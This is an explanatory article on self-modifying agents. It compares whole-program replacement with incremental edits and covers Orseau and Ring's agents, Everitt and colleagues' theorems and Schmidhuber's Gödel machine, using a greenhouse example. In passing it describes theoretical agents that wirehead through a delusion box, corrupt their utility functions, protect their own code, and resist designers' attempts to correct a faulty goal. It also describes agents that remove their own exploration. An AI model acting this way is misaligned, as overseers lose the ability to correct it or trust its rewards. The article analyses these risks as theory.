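# Whole-program replacement and incremental self-modification in self-improving agents

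## What does it mean for an agent to replace its program or to change part of it?

A self-improving agent is a computer system that acts in some environment and also changes its own program to do better later. In the 1960s, I. J. Good speculated that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". By the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as pieces of Lisp code that it could edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from this early work to today's agents, which wrap a large language model in editable prompts, tools and control code.

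Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, an example of ordinary machine learning, got better with practice, but its learning method stayed as Samuel had written it. A self-improving agent can also change its learning method. Programs that alter their own instructions while running are called self-modifying code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such programs are usually less predictable, which makes errors harder to find and raises security concerns.

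An agent can choose a complete new program and run it, or it can change one part of its current program and keep the rest. The difference is smaller than it sounds, and a toy example helps show what it is.

### A greenhouse agent

For example, an agent might heat a greenhouse by reading the thermometer every hour and picking a heater setting. Its *predictor* uses the temperature record to forecast the next six hours under a possible setting. Its *planner* runs the predictor for each of ten settings, scores the forecasts and picks the setting with the best score. At midnight a third part, the *updater*, reviews the day's record and edits the code of the predictor or the planner.

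The agent's *program* is everything it runs, which here means the predictor, the planner and the updater. Its *policy* is the part that selects actions, here the predictor and the planner together. But Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, uses "policy" for all of a learner's modifiable components, so a learner with an editable learning algorithm has a "self-modifying policy". In that usage, the updater is also part of the policy if anything can edit it. The *utility function* is the formal measure by which the agent evaluates futures. For the greenhouse, it could be one point for every hour between 15 and 25 °C, minus a tenth of a point per litre of fuel, summed over the season. The *successor* is whatever program runs after the midnight edit, and its updater makes the following night's edit.

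An agent performs a *whole-program replacement* when it selects a complete next program, even if it copies much of that program from the old one, and an *incremental self-modification* when it selects a change to part of its program and leaves the rest running. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) represents whole-program replacement by writing each action as a pair, aₜ = (ǎₜ, pₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ is what the agent does to the world at time t and pₜ₊₁ names the policy that will choose the next action. The names can be strings of program code that an interpreter runs. Each policy also serves as the updater, since it picks the policy that follows it. An agent that doesn't change itself names its current policy again.

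A greenhouse agent that replaces its whole program would output "heater at 3" together with the full text of its next program. One that changes only part of its program would output the same heater setting with an edit such as "in the predictor, halve the heat-loss constant". *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) contrasts an agent that decides what its next version should be with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility.

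The line between learning and self-modification depends on what one counts as the program. Suppose the predictor holds an estimate of how fast the greenhouse loses heat, and a fixed rule corrects that estimate every hour. Everitt and colleagues would not call this self-modification, because they define a policy as a function from the entire history to the next action, and a fixed updating rule is one such function however much the estimate changes. They treat Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state, the same way. Ren and colleagues instead count lasting updates to a model's parameters as self-modification if the agent's own behaviour supplies the learning signal. They don't count changes to temporary state such as working memory. Either convention is workable, but a result proved under one may not hold under the other.

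### Scope, size, reversal and acceptance

An agent's changes to its own program can vary independently in how large they are, what they are allowed to alter, how long they last and what test they have to pass. The phrase "the agent can rewrite itself" suggests a change that is large, unrestricted and permanent, but a change can have only some of these properties.

The *editable scope* is the set of parts that a modification may change. In the greenhouse, it includes only the predictor and the planner, so no modification can change the updater. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and tests the results on programming benchmarks, also has a fixed part. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), it relies on a handcrafted mechanism to produce the instructions for each self-improvement. *Hyperagents* addresses this by putting the agent that does the tasks and the agent that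 modifies it into one editable program, as if the greenhouse updater could edit itself. Other designers limit the editable scope deliberately. In ENPIRE, a robotics system described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), an agent may rewrite training code and change the learning method, but only within fixed robot tasks, safety interfaces and reset conditions.

Theorists often assume unlimited scope because it is the worst case. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses the argument that any limit on the harm an agent does itself when it can change anything also holds for an agent that can change less. Results about reaching the best program do not carry over, because a narrower scope may exclude that program.

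Size is how much a given step changes, and an agent with a wide scope can still make small changes. The Gödel machine, an agent that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful, may rewrite all of its software. Yet Schmidhuber's first example only shifts the share of running time between the search for proofs and the code that deals with the environment, and he expects that limited rewrites will often be easier to prove useful than total ones. He imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm and shops that close at 8.30. It has no time to optimise the route, but it can prove that it should set off now, and a small change to its policy is enough to make it do so. In an environment where repeating one rewarding action forever is best, a Gödel machine may instead delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

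Designers can also ask an agent with a wide scope to make small changes. The task prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) asks for exactly one focused change in behaviour, made through the smallest coherent set of components, and puts tests and benchmark code off limits. The same prompt gives the acceptance conditions in a separate field. None of these instructions limits how much effect a short edit can have. If the updater flips one sign in the planner's scoring line, the greenhouse gets the worst of the ten settings every hour.

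Self-modifications also differ in how they can be *reversed*. The success-story algorithm, which undoes past changes that were not followed by a rise in reward, doesn't need a copy of the complete program. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997), the algorithm saves only the components about to change on a stack, so that it can restore them later. An agent that replaces its whole program can also keep the old version, but it needs code to restore it. If the agent can edit that code, a bad successor may no longer contain it.

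Some parts of an agent are easier to restore than others. Ren and colleagues describe edits to prompts, memory, tools and control logic as more reversible than updates to a model's parameters. Rollback also restores only the program, not what the program has changed in the world. If seedlings freeze under this week's planner, restoring last week's will not revive them. Schmidhuber and colleagues account for this by never resetting the clock in their set-up, so a failed change uses up part of the learner's single life.

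The *acceptance rule* is the condition a proposed change must meet before the agent makes or keeps it, such as a proof, a test score or an expected value. In EURISKO, a user's judgment largely served as the rule. Ren and colleagues, citing a 1987 criticism, point out that the program's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its outputs and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

The scope of a change also does not determine the rule for accepting it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists two systems that differ greatly in scope but both judge changes by measured performance. Gödel Agent can rewrite its own executable logic, including the logic it uses for later rewrites. Despite its name, it selects descendants by benchmark score, not by proof. Growing Harness makes local code edits where failures occurred and rolls back those that reduce success on held-out tasks.

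A rule for accepting changes to a program protects only the qualities it measures. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examines agents that write a task program, let it run and then revise it, keeping a new version only if it performs the task better. This loop doesn't measure how reliable the program's own error checks are, so a version with poor checks passes as easily as one with good checks.

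### Every edit is a replacement, and every replacement an edit

Whole-program replacement and editing can reach exactly the same programs. An edit e is a rule that takes a program and returns a program. Applying e to the current program p gives a complete program e(p), which an agent that selects complete programs could have selected directly. Conversely, an agent that makes edits can reach any complete program q with the edit "delete everything and write q", so every replacement is also an edit.

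The argument assumes that edits can change any part of the program and can be any size. If part of the program is off limits, editing and replacement are still equivalent as long as a replacement must reproduce that part exactly. If the size of an edit is capped, they are not equivalent in a single step.

To output a near-copy of itself, an agent needs its own full description. This seems to lead to an infinite regress, since the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on. Schmidhuber argues that this is not a fundamental problem, because a piece of software may include a program that prints that software.

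The remaining differences between replacing a whole program and modifying it incrementally are in how an agent finds, checks, evaluates and reverses changes. The difference is clearest in finding them. If the greenhouse program is 10,000 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, a number with about 3,000 digits. Only 10,000 edits flip one bit, and about 50 million flip two. An agent that tries small changes to its current program therefore has far fewer candidates to search, though it may never reach a good program that is very different. An agent that outputs complete programs can get the same saving by starting with those that differ least from its own, because the saving comes from the order of the search.

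*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) compares two ways for an agent to find a change to itself. In the original Gödel machine proposal, the proof searcher enumerates theorems until one happens to state that a self-modification would be beneficial. The 2013 paper instead proposes constraining the architecture in advance and letting experience drive the changes.

It can be easier to prove that a change is worthwhile when most of the program stays the same. The proof only has to show which option has the higher utility, without computing either utility. Schmidhuber gives the example of a subroutine that the agent can make twice as fast with negligible effort, which is worth doing whatever the exact utilities are. The rest of the program is the same in both versions, so it cancels out of the comparison, which doesn't happen when the agent rewrites the whole program.

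Changing one part at a time can keep an agent from adopting an improvement that requires changing two parts together. Suppose a forecast every ten minutes would serve the greenhouse better than an hourly one. If the updater changes only the predictor, the planner misreads the longer list and the plants suffer. Changing only the planner also causes a mismatch, because it then expects ten-minute forecasts and receives hourly ones. An acceptance rule that tests after every single-part edit will reject each of these edits, even though it would accept them together. However, when a one-part edit does pass, the agent has a better idea of what helped and can undo that edit alone.

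### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee in this field is a conditional statement that if certain assumptions hold, every change that passes the acceptance rule has a certain property. If an assumption fails, the statement is still true but no longer applies to the agent. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, Steunebrink makes this complaint about proofs of success in a specified environment, because designers cannot foresee every environment their agent will meet, and the proof may not apply in the unforeseen ones. The value of a guarantee also depends on which property it covers.

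*Optimality* means that nothing in a stated set of alternatives would have done better, so a claim of optimality depends on what the set includes. For the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber compares making the present rewrite with waiting for the machine's proof searcher to produce another. The comparison excludes programs that the searcher could never justify, however good they are.

*No worse than before* requires only that the successor's utility be at least that of the old program. Schmidhuber's relaxed version of his theorem replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", which allows a change that does nothing. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires the strict inequality, J(L′) > J(L), where J measures the performance of a learner L and of its revision L′. Even the strict version guarantees very little by itself, since a revised planner that saves one drop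 of fuel a year would satisfy it.

*Observed improvement* concerns the past. The success-story algorithm guarantees that every surviving change marks the start of a period with a higher average rate of reward than the period before it, measured up to the latest check. This doesn't show that the change caused the increase, because the agent has one life and no control run. A warm spring would also raise the greenhouse's score. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that they assume surviving changes will stay useful, and that an agent that never changes anything meets the criterion trivially.

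*Preservation of goals* is a guarantee about which utility function the successors serve. Without it, a successor can meet the other guarantees and still do badly by the original utility function. If the greenhouse updater could edit the utility function, for example, it could award full marks at any temperature, and a successor that let the plants freeze would score perfectly. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent avoids this if it starts with an optimal policy, foresees how its modifications will affect its later actions, and judges those futures by its current utility function. Every policy it actually adopts then acts optimally by the first utility function. The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities do not depend on the modifications themselves. It also applies when the designers got the first utility function wrong, in which case the agent will resist their attempts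 to correct it.

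## What happens when an agent chooses its whole next program at every step?

An agent that chooses its complete next program at every step has to predict what each candidate would do in the world and which program that candidate would choose next. The early models of such agents give them unlimited computing power, so computation doesn't limit these predictions. The remaining problem is how the agent should value a future in which a different program makes the decisions.

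### Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agents

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published two companion papers on this question in 2011. Both start from AIXI, which considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives each a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* lets the agent change its own code and the environment read it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* also lets the environment write to the code.

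At each step the agent outputs an action for the world and a description of its next program. The environment returns an observation and the program c that will actually run, which may not be the one the agent proposed. The initial program picks the output a with the highest value v:

v(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

Here h is the history so far, o is everything the environment might return (including c), and ρ is the probability the agent gives it. The history one step later is h′, u is its utility, and w sets how much that moment counts. The term c(h′) is the output that the next program would produce. AIXI's formula has the best available action there instead, because AIXI assumes it will still be choosing. If a candidate program would leave the greenhouse heater off whatever the weather, the initial program lowers that candidate's score for every cold hour that follows.

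An agent that chooses its whole next program can turn itself into something that no longer optimises its utility function. Orseau and Ring call such agents "mortal". An environment that reads the agent's code can even reward it for making this change. In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered more reward than it could otherwise earn if it makes itself permanently unable to do anything except some default action. A utility-maximising agent accepts, which is the right choice by its own utility function. If it has misjudged the offer, it gets very little reward and can no longer act to recover.

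Whether an agent takes the gambit depends on what it values. Ring and Orseau compare four kinds:

- A *reinforcement-learning* agent values the reward contained in its latest observation.
- A *goal-seeking* agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a fixed goal.
- A *prediction-seeking* agent gets utility whenever it predicts its next observation correctly.
- A *knowledge-seeking* agent values ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

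They add a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its original code is running and 0 otherwise. This agent would have to refuse the gambit, since changing its code would reduce its utility to 0 whatever the reward.

Ring and Orseau also give the agents a *delusion box*, which lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. A greenhouse agent, for example, could replace the thermometer reading with any number. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. If it would earn an average reward of r without using the box, then believing the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r) is enough to make it do this. For r = 0.5, that probability is two in three. The goal-seeking agent fakes the observations that count as success, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids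 relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the world from invented observations. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the reward-seeking case with rats that "wirehead" when scientists let them stimulate their own reward circuits.

The delusion box also gives an agent a reason to protect its code. Suppose the environment can replace a reinforcement-learning agent only with a simpleton that sets the box to output zero reward. The reward is always 1 while the original code runs and always 0 after a replacement. The agent's reward equals the survival agent's utility at every step, so the two agents behave identically if they both know their environment fully. Ring and Orseau think the result holds more widely, but their argument covers only this special case.

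They present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments". In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) notes that the arguments about the delusion box are not complete proofs. To prevent self-delusion, he proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world, so that a faked thermometer reading doesn't count as a warm greenhouse. He supports this proposal with two worked examples, not a general proof. He does prove, under some assumptions, that agents won't choose to modify their utility functions.

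### Policy modification and utility modification

Hibbard had shown that some optimal policy does not modify itself, but his result did not rule out other optimal policies that make harmful changes. Everitt and colleagues strengthened this result, seeking a guarantee that covers every optimal policy.

In the *policy modification* model, each action includes the name of the next policy. Names are necessary because a policy is a function from histories to outputs, and those outputs include the choice of a next policy, so there are always more policies than names. Therefore, even an agent that can replace its whole program cannot reach every conceivable policy.

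In the *utility modification* model, the agent outputs a world action and its next utility function, then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. Choosing a utility function need not limit which policies the agent can follow, at least in the ordinary setting without self-modification, where every policy is optimal for some utility function. For any policy, one can write a utility function that assigns the maximum value exactly when the latest action is the one that policy would have taken.

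The agents in these models differ in how they value an output. Let aₖ be the output at step k and h′ the history one step later. E averages over what the agent might perceive, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later utility. V(h′; π) is the value of following policy π from then on. For an agent making its plans at step 1, with utility function u₁, the three value functions are:

| Agent | Value of output aₖ | Whose utility function scores the result? | Whose policy chooses the next output? |
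|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₖ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′; π)] | The successor's | The current one |
| Ignorant | E[u₁(h′) + γV(h′; π)] | The original | The current one |
| Realistic | E[u₁(h′) + γV(h′; πₖ₊₁)] | The original | The successor's |

The ignorant agent plans as if its actions could not affect its later choices. Designers get this kind of agent if they treat it as separate from its environment. The realistic value function includes the successor's own output in its formula for the future and is equivalent to the one Orseau and Ring used in 2011.

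### Two hours in the greenhouse

Suppose a greenhouse agent faces two cold hours. Its original utility function u₁ assigns 0.8 points to an hour with the heater on (1 for the warmth, minus 0.2 for fuel) and 0 to an hour with it off. The agent can adopt a new utility function u′, which awards 1 point whatever happens, but only at the start of the first hour. An agent with u′ has no reason to burn fuel, so assume it leaves the heater off. With only two hours, discounting is unnecessary.

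| Agent | Value of keeping u₁ | Value of adopting u′ | Choice | Actual points by u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Adopts u′ | 0 |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | Either | 1.6 or 0.8 |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | Keeps u₁ | 1.6 |

The hedonistic agent scores the first hour by u′ as well, so it doesn't heat then either. The ignorant agent heats in the first hour and expects to heat in the second, because it assumes it will still follow its current policy. It therefore values the two options equally and may adopt u′ by accident. The realistic agent foresees that the second hour would be cold after the switch, so it prefers not to switch. It would be indifferent if the agent with u′ happened to leave the heater on, but then the switch would do no harm.

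### Why the theorems hold

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For hedonistic agents, utility is at most 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A policy that always selects a utility function that equals 1 whatever happens has this value, so it is optimal.

An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will make all its later choices. If two policies take the same world action but choose different successors, the agent gives them the same value because the successor never enters the calculation. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore switch to any successor, including one that damages its own hardware.

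The theorem on realistic agents is the formal version of the goal-preservation guarantee. If the first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic value function, then at every step t of the history that actually unfolds, the running policy chooses an output as good as π₁ would have chosen:

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Q₁ is the realistic value of an output, measured by u₁. The proof is by induction on the time step. Suppose the policy at step t chooses optimally but names a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible percept. Naming π₁ instead would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so naming π₁ has a strictly higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that the choice at step t was optimal.

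Everitt and colleagues admit that a realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since its value function is defined as expected u₁-utility. The theorem's substantive claim is about successors, and it holds however an optimal agent breaks ties. A successor may contain terrible instructions for situations that cannot arise, but those instructions never affect its behavior.

Besides resisting corrections to a faulty utility function, a realistic agent that is designed to learn its utility function over time will want to modify itself to stop learning and keep the one it has. If designers make it try random actions to explore, it may remove the exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem also does not rule out the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues' agents cannot gain by rewriting u₁, but a reinforcement-learning agent can still fake the rewards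 that u₁ counts while keeping its utility function and policy intact.

### When the environment computes the agent

In the models so far, a separate and unlimited machine runs the agent's program. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that machine in stages. They begin with an agent that has fixed memory and a fixed number of computing steps per turn. The agent must produce both its action and its next policy within those limits, or the system substitutes default values.

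They then move the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines the actual one. This agent could in principle predict that engineers will upgrade its code next month, a possibility AIXI cannot represent. But no reinforcement-learning agent in this setting can be the best in every environment, because for any given agent there is an environment that reads its code and always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

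Finally, the environment itself computes the agent. There are no separate actions or observations left, only the successive states π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on of the memory that holds the agent. The value of a sequence of states is:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over every possible next state, ρ is the probability of each state, and γₜ is the weight on time t. The programmers choose only π₁, the program they install, and its length cannot exceed the number of bits they are prepared to write. Everything afterwards follows from the environment's computation.

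Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its "heart", and its utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, which may require cells that detect and avoid gliders. The boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may disappear soon after the start, and then it makes little sense to ask whether the agent replaced its program or the world changed it.

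Embedding also weakens the theorem about realistic agents. An environment that reads code can violate the proof's assumption that an agent's modifications don't affect what it perceives. In the Simpleton Gambit, for example, an agent that names π₁ again loses the payment, so the proof can't establish that π₁ does at least as well as any rival. A realistic agent would accept a genuine offer because accepting yields more u₁-utility.

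### The cost of choosing a program

None of these models gives the agent a practical way to find its next program. Suppose the greenhouse agent can tell 20 temperatures apart. To evaluate one candidate program over six hours, it has to consider 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sequences of readings. It would have to repeat this for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of the length it uses now, and each candidate may name further programs during those six hours.

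Orseau and Ring limit the resources of the program that runs, but not the resources used to search for it. They describe their definition of the best bounded agent as uncomputable, although the agent it picks out is computable. They also deal with self-reference outside the agent, by evaluating every possible agent and choosing the one with the highest value, so the agent need not be able to reason about itself. Fallenstein and Soares use a similar model, but their agent makes the decision itself and approves a rewrite only if it finds a proof.

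Assuming optimality leaves out the same work, because someone has to find π₁ before the theorem about realistic agents applies. Once π₁ is found, the agent gains nothing by changing, and Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that never modifies itself. The theorem explains why a perfect agent would not ruin itself, but not how an imperfect one would improve. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* studies agents that choose imperfectly.

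A policy in these models has no parts, such as a predictor or planner, that the agent could change separately. Two programs that produce the same outputs count as the same policy, even if one is twice as fast. Everitt and colleagues mention faster code as an example of a beneficial self-modification, but speed has no value in their formulas unless it changes what the agent does in the world.

### Would partial edits change the theorems?

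Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose any policy on its list at any time. If the list contains only the agent's own policy, the model reduces to an ordinary agent that cannot change itself. They do not work out the case in between, where each program has its own short list of permitted edits, but one can follow their proofs to see which results would still hold if "no edit" were always on the list.

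A hedonistic agent would still corrupt its utility function if any permitted edit could change it. If the greenhouse agent could widen its target range of 15–25 °C by only one degree at each end per night, it couldn't give every outcome the top score in one edit. But the wider range never scores lower than the old one, so the agent would keep widening it. Putting the utility function outside the editable scope would stop this, whereas limiting the size of edits would only slow it down. The ignorant agent would be just as indifferent among small edits as among large ones, and a small edit can be enough to ruin it.

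The guarantee for realistic agents also holds if the first program achieves the highest expected u₁-utility possible for any way of acting. Each edit it makes must then lead to a successor that does as well as possible from that point on, whatever the agent perceives next, because any shortfall would have lowered the first program's expected utility below the maximum. The same reasoning applies to every later program, and it does not depend on the number or size of the available edits.

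Whole-program replacement makes it easier to assume that an optimal program is available. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the list of names lacks an optimal policy, one can always add a name for it. If the agent can make only partial edits, adding that name would mean letting it jump to the best program from anywhere, which the restriction forbids.

Foresight helps a realistic agent make edits that only work together, such as those for the greenhouse's switch to ten-minute forecasts. If the agent were limited to one edit per night, it could change the predictor on Monday night and perform badly on Tuesday, because it foresees that its successor will change the planner on Tuesday night. It would do this whenever the later gain outweighed Tuesday's loss.

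## How does the Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself, and what does its theorem guarantee?

The Gödel machine can start with a mediocre program and look for a better one while it runs. This search uses up part of the machine's lifetime. Before it makes any change, it must prove that switching to the new program is worth more than continuing with the current one.

### The parts of the machine

The machine has a single lifetime of T time steps and executes one elementary operation in each. At the start, its program, p, has two parts that share the processor. The *problem solver* deals with the environment and can be any method available to the designers, such as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The *proof searcher* looks for changes to p that it can prove beneficial. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink, who worked on building a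 Gödel machine, says the two parts also need a scheduler to divide the time between them. The searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

In the greenhouse example, the predictor and the planner would together form the problem solver. The proof searcher would replace the updater and could make a change at any time, not only at midnight.

Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

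u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the complete state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and r(t) is the reward at step t. Because the sum covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, a rewrite can be worthwhile even if it first causes a long period of losses. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year lifetime that proves it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware. Designers can choose a different utility function, such as worst-case reward, as long as they can define it formally.

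The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers put into p. There are six kinds:

- *Hardware axioms* describe how each instruction changes the machine's state.
- *Reward axioms* give the costs of computing and acting, and the value of particular inputs. In the greenhouse, one of them would award a point for every hour between 15 and 25 °C.
- *Environment axioms* limit how the world can respond. They might list a set of probability distributions and state that the true one is among them.
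- *Uncertainty and string axioms* supply the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling.
- *Initial-state axioms* record what the machine's storage held at the start, including p.
- *Utility axioms* define u.

The hardware and initial-state axioms make it possible to prove how any program on the machine will run, including the proof searcher itself. Hutter's earlier systems also had built-in proof searchers, but those searchers could not change, so any slowness in them was permanent. A Gödel machine can speed up its searcher if it can prove that the benefit outweighs the computation needed to make the change.

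### From a candidate to a rewrite

The searcher tries *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. A technique can add to a proof an axiom or a conclusion that follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. It can also delete lines to free storage. Schmidhuber chose these operations so that no technique can write an invalid line, so the machine doesn't have to verify a finished proof separately.

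A technique can also turn an observation into a theorem by reading part of the machine's storage and adding a line that states what that part contained at that moment. The machine can then use in its proofs a thermometer reading, or the output of a program it has already run, without deriving either from the axioms. Some parts of storage, such as the pointer to the current instruction, change when the machine reads them, so the operation first checks for this and adds nothing if the reading would be unreliable.

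Finally, a technique can name a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*. This is the program that would carry out the change, and it can overwrite all of p or a single constant in the planner. Whole-program replacement and incremental self-modification therefore have to pass the same acceptance rule, which is a proof of the *target theorem*:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

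The *switchbit* is a bit of storage that starts at 0. The symbol ⊕ means "the state at time t₁, but with the bit set to this value". The left-hand side is the utility if switchprog takes over at t₁, and the right-hand side is the utility if p keeps running, including its search for other rewrites.

The theorem is about a specific future moment, t₁, because checking a proof and switching both take time. When a technique calls for a check, the machine does the following:

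1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
2. It works out whether it can still set the switchbit before t₁. If it can't, it goes back to searching.
3. It sets the switchbit to 1 and waits until the clock has passed t₁.
4. It transfers control to switchprog.

Nothing else can set the switchbit or start switchprog. Once running, switchprog can rewrite everything except the parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

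Both sides of the inequality use the machine's current utility function, so the machine, like a realistic agent, evaluates any new utility function by the current one.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's *Global Optimality Theorem* assumes that the utility function can be formalised and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. Under these assumptions, any rewrite the machine makes by proving a target theorem is "globally optimal" in the sense that starting the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

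In the proof, the machine can either run switchprog at t₁ or leave p as it is. If it leaves p alone, p will keep searching and may later find and run any number of other rewrites, so the value of leaving p alone already includes the value of those rewrites. If waiting were better, the machine could not have proved that switching is better, assuming its axioms are consistent.

Most of the work happens in the target theorem. The Global Optimality Theorem just spells out what the right-hand side of the inequality contains.

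However, consistency is too weak an assumption for the proof's last step, because consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose the greenhouse machine has an axiom that a fuel lorry comes every Monday. It might then prove that it should adopt a planner that empties the tank on Sunday night. If the lorry doesn't come, the seedlings freeze, even though the axioms are consistent. A proof that switching is better guarantees that it really is better only if the axioms are also true of the machine and its environment.

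If the target theorem is relaxed from ">" to "≥", the machine only has to prove that switching is at least as good as waiting. A pointless rewrite will usually fail even this test, because the utility function counts the time a switch takes. But when the machine can no longer affect its score, for example because the greenhouse season is over and the points are final, switching and waiting are equally good. Every rewrite then passes, including one that erases the program.

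### A worked example

Suppose a machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and currently earns 0.1 points per step. Any switch takes 1,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. The proof searcher has just found a rewrite that would raise the rate to 0.2. If the search continues, it will find another at step 100,000 that raises the rate to 0.3. The machine could install a version of the first rewrite that deletes the proof searcher or one that keeps it.

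| Choice | Calculation | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Switch now and delete the searcher | 999,000 × 0.2 | 199,800 |
| Wait, then switch at step 100,000 | 100,000 × 0.1 + 899,000 × 0.3 | 279,700 |
| Switch now, keep the searcher, and switch again at step 100,000 | 99,000 × 0.2 + 899,000 × 0.3 | 289,500 |

A machine that considered only the immediate reward rate would accept either form of the first rewrite, because both double that rate. Under the target theorem, the form that deletes the searcher earns 79,900 fewer points than waiting, while the form that keeps it earns 9,800 more. The machine may therefore make this rewrite only if it keeps the searcher, whether switchprog writes out a complete new program that includes a copy of the searcher or edits only the problem solver.

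Deleting the searcher can still be the right choice if further searching would gain little. With the other numbers unchanged, switching now and deleting the searcher is better than waiting if the second rewrite would either arrive after step 499,500 or raise the rate to less than about 0.211.

The two forms of the rewrite also differ in how much the machine has to prove. To justify deleting the searcher, it has to prove that its own search won't find anything much better for a long time, which it may be unable to do. Keeping the searcher is easier to justify. If the new program will make the same later discovery at the same step, the rewards after that step are the same whether the machine switches now or waits, so they cancel out of the comparison. Switching now then earns more reward as long as the next discovery is more than 2,000 steps away, whatever reward rate that discovery brings.

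This assumes that the new program searches as fast as the old one. In the original example, though, the switch would still be worthwhile if it delayed the second rewrite by less than 98,000 steps.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power has to pass up improvements that it can't prove are beneficial. A real machine will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long for its time or storage. The search also takes processor time from the problem solver. If the solver could earn 0.12 points per step with the processor to itself, a machine that earns 0.1 while searching and never finds a rewrite loses 20,000 points over a million steps. The theorem doesn't cover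 this loss because it applies only to rewrites that the machine makes.

The difficulty of the proofs depends on the task and the axioms. Schmidhuber describes an easy case in which the initial problem solver is AIXI(t,l), a time-limited version of Hutter's agent that has to examine every proof up to a certain length before its first action. If repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, a few extra axioms can give the machine a short proof that it should abandon this preparation and start pressing.

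Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber argues that this does not restrict a Gödel machine to proving trivial improvements, because the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a typical machine has to deal with only the limited number of events in its lifetime.

He also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is less convincing, because engineers regularly adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove beneficial. A gardener could try a new planner for a week and keep it if the plants do well. A Gödel machine can also run experiments and use the results in its proofs, but it must still prove from its axioms that the change is worth making.

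The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the axioms fit the world. To handle uncertainty, Schmidhuber includes the standard axioms of probability, so that the machine can prove statements about expected reward. He extends this to computers that make random errors, where no theorem is certain and statements are only true with some probability. Probabilistic axioms prevent some contradictions, since an unlikely event doesn't refute an axiom that gave it a small probability. But the machine still depends on the probabilities its designers gave it. If they left the true distribution out of the set it considers, a valid proof can lead it to make a harmful rewrite.

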